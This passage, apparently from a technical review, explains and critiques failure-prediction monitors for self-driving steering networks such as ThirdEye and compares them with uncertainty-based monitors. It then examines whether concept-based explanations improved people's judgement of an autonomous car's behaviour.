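1. For each frame, it adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps. This technique is called SmoothGrad.
2. It turns the averaged map into a single score.
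3. It fits a probability distribution to the scores from normal driving, and sets a threshold that only a chosen share of them, such as 5 per cent, would cross.
4. While the car drives, it raises an alarm when the score crosses the threshold.

Stocco and colleagues tried three scores. One is the average brightness of the map. Another is the error of a network trained to reconstruct normal maps. The third, which a later comparison used as ThirdEye's best version, is the average change from one map to the next:

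D_t = (1/P) Σ_p (h_t(p) − h_{t−1}(p))

Here h_t(p) is the value of the map at pixel p, and P is the number of values. In the paper's formula, increases and decreases cancel out, so D_t is the change in average brightness. If all the highlighting moved from the lane lines to the sky while its total stayed the same, the score would be zero. Taking the absolute value of each difference would fix this.

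The tests covered more than 70 simulated drives with over 350 failures, such as leaving the road. Some drives took place in bad weather or darkness, and others used deliberately faulty versions of the network in sunny weather. The paper reports that ThirdEye predicted 98 per cent of failures up to three seconds ahead. At the simulator's usual 30 miles per hour, the car travels about 40 metres in three seconds.

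### Comparison with other monitors

Two of ThirdEye's creators later took part in a less favourable comparison. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested it on 265 failures from the same collection of drives, against three kinds of monitor:

- SelfOracle trains a network to reconstruct normal camera images and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor.
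- Monte Carlo dropout runs the steering network many times with random units switched off and measures how much its outputs vary.
- A deep ensemble consists of several steering networks trained from different random starting weights, and the monitor measures how much they disagree.

The table gives averages over three sets of drives and over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. Recall is the share of failures that a monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. The F₃ score combines the two but gives more weight to recall, because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

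| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94% |

ThirdEye still caught most failures, including 82 per cent at three seconds, but about three in four of its alarms were false. Its threshold allowed false alarms in 5 per cent of normal periods. With one-second periods, that is one false alarm every 20 seconds, which few drivers would tolerate. ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles. If this refers to the ensemble of five, which took 2.5 milliseconds per image, ThirdEye took about a quarter of a second per image.

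Grewal and colleagues chose the best settings for each monitor using the same failures on which they reported results, so all of these scores may be somewhat optimistic. The ensembles consisted of newly trained, sound networks, while the failures came from existing recordings of other networks. Disagreement within an ensemble therefore seems to show that an image was difficult for sound networks, rather than that the driving network was uncertain, though it can still be a good warning of failure.

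ThirdEye predicted 95 per cent of the faulty networks' failures, compared with 57 per cent for SelfOracle. The weather in these drives was normal, so a monitor that uses only the images can detect little wrong until the car starts to drift. ThirdEye's advantage here is the best evidence that the maps contain useful information about the network itself. The ensemble of five predicted 92 per cent of the same failures and gave no false alarms.

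*XMutant* (2025) uses ThirdEye's scores during simulated testing of driving systems. A high rate of false alarms matters less there than on the road.

### Predicting failure with an unfaithful map

A saliency map can predict failure without faithfully showing which image regions the steering depends on, as long as it changes more before failures than at other times. For example, fog weakens the activations of a steering network's early layers. This would make a VisualBackProp map fade, and a monitor could use the fading to give a useful warning. But VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers, so it couldn't warn of a fault there until the car's position had changed enough to alter the images.

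ThirdEye's score depends even less on whether the map highlights the right places. The average brightness and the average change, as defined in the paper, would stay the same if someone shuffled the pixels of every map in the same way. The shuffled maps would predict failures just as well, even though they would be useless as explanations. The 98 per cent detection rate is therefore no evidence that the maps correctly locate what the network uses.

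A faithful map also does not guarantee a warning. For the policy that brakes for the dashboard light, a faithful map repeatedly highlights the light during normal driving, so a monitor trained on these maps classifies that pattern as normal. If the light is off as the car approaches a pedestrian, the map may still look normal. Such a monitor detects unfamiliar conditions well, but it will miss a bad habit present throughout training. An ensemble can also miss the habit if all its networks learned it. MoNet's entropy has a similar weakness, because a wrong decision can fit a familiar manoeuvre perfectly.

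### How explanations affect people's judgement

A person could still notice that a policy relies on the wrong cues if an explanation makes this visible. In the Breakout study described earlier, saliency maps helped some students identify the sounder agent. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested explanations on a real car and then in a controlled study with 120 people. Their explanations used named concepts instead of saliency maps, and their planner took a list of detected objects as input instead of camera images.

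The planner normally scores candidate trajectories and picks the best. Kenny and colleagues replaced its final layer with a classifier for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", followed by a new layer that scores each trajectory from the concepts alone. They froze the rest of the network. Driving performance in simulation changed by less than 1 per cent.

The paper calls its explanations causally faithful because every decision passes through the concepts. The decisions do depend on the concept scores, but a score may not measure the concept it is named after. On held-out data, the classifier's average precision was 23 per cent, so when it reported a concept, the label was usually wrong.

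In tests on a closed course and a private lot, the safety driver's first guess about the car's behaviour was wrong in three situations:

| What happened | Driver's first belief | Concept display | What a check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stopped before a pick-up zone | The zone made it stop | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The car moved again once it was further from the parked cars |
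| The car stopped beside a traffic cone | The cone made it stop | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, with no vehicle there | It stopped at the same place after the cone was removed |
| The car stopped for a cyclist | The planner had seen the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | A separate rule-based system had stopped the car |

The cone seemed a plausible cause of the action but had nothing to do with it. The cyclist case shows that an explanation of the planner may not explain the car's behavior, because the planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. An explanation also rightly made the driver trust the car less. After seeing the low reading, the driver began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds.

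The online study recreated these three situations. Half of the design was a control condition in which people received a generic explanation instead of the concepts. Participants rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken belief at an average of 3.37 with the concepts and 5.46 with the generic explanation, a large and statistically significant difference.

This is good evidence that the explanations corrected these particular mistakes. But the driver's belief was wrong in all three situations, so participants who just accepted what the display showed would also have scored well. Kenny and colleagues could distinguish better judgement from greater trust in the display by adding situations where the driver is right and the display is wrong. In those situations, participants who understand the car should side with the driver.
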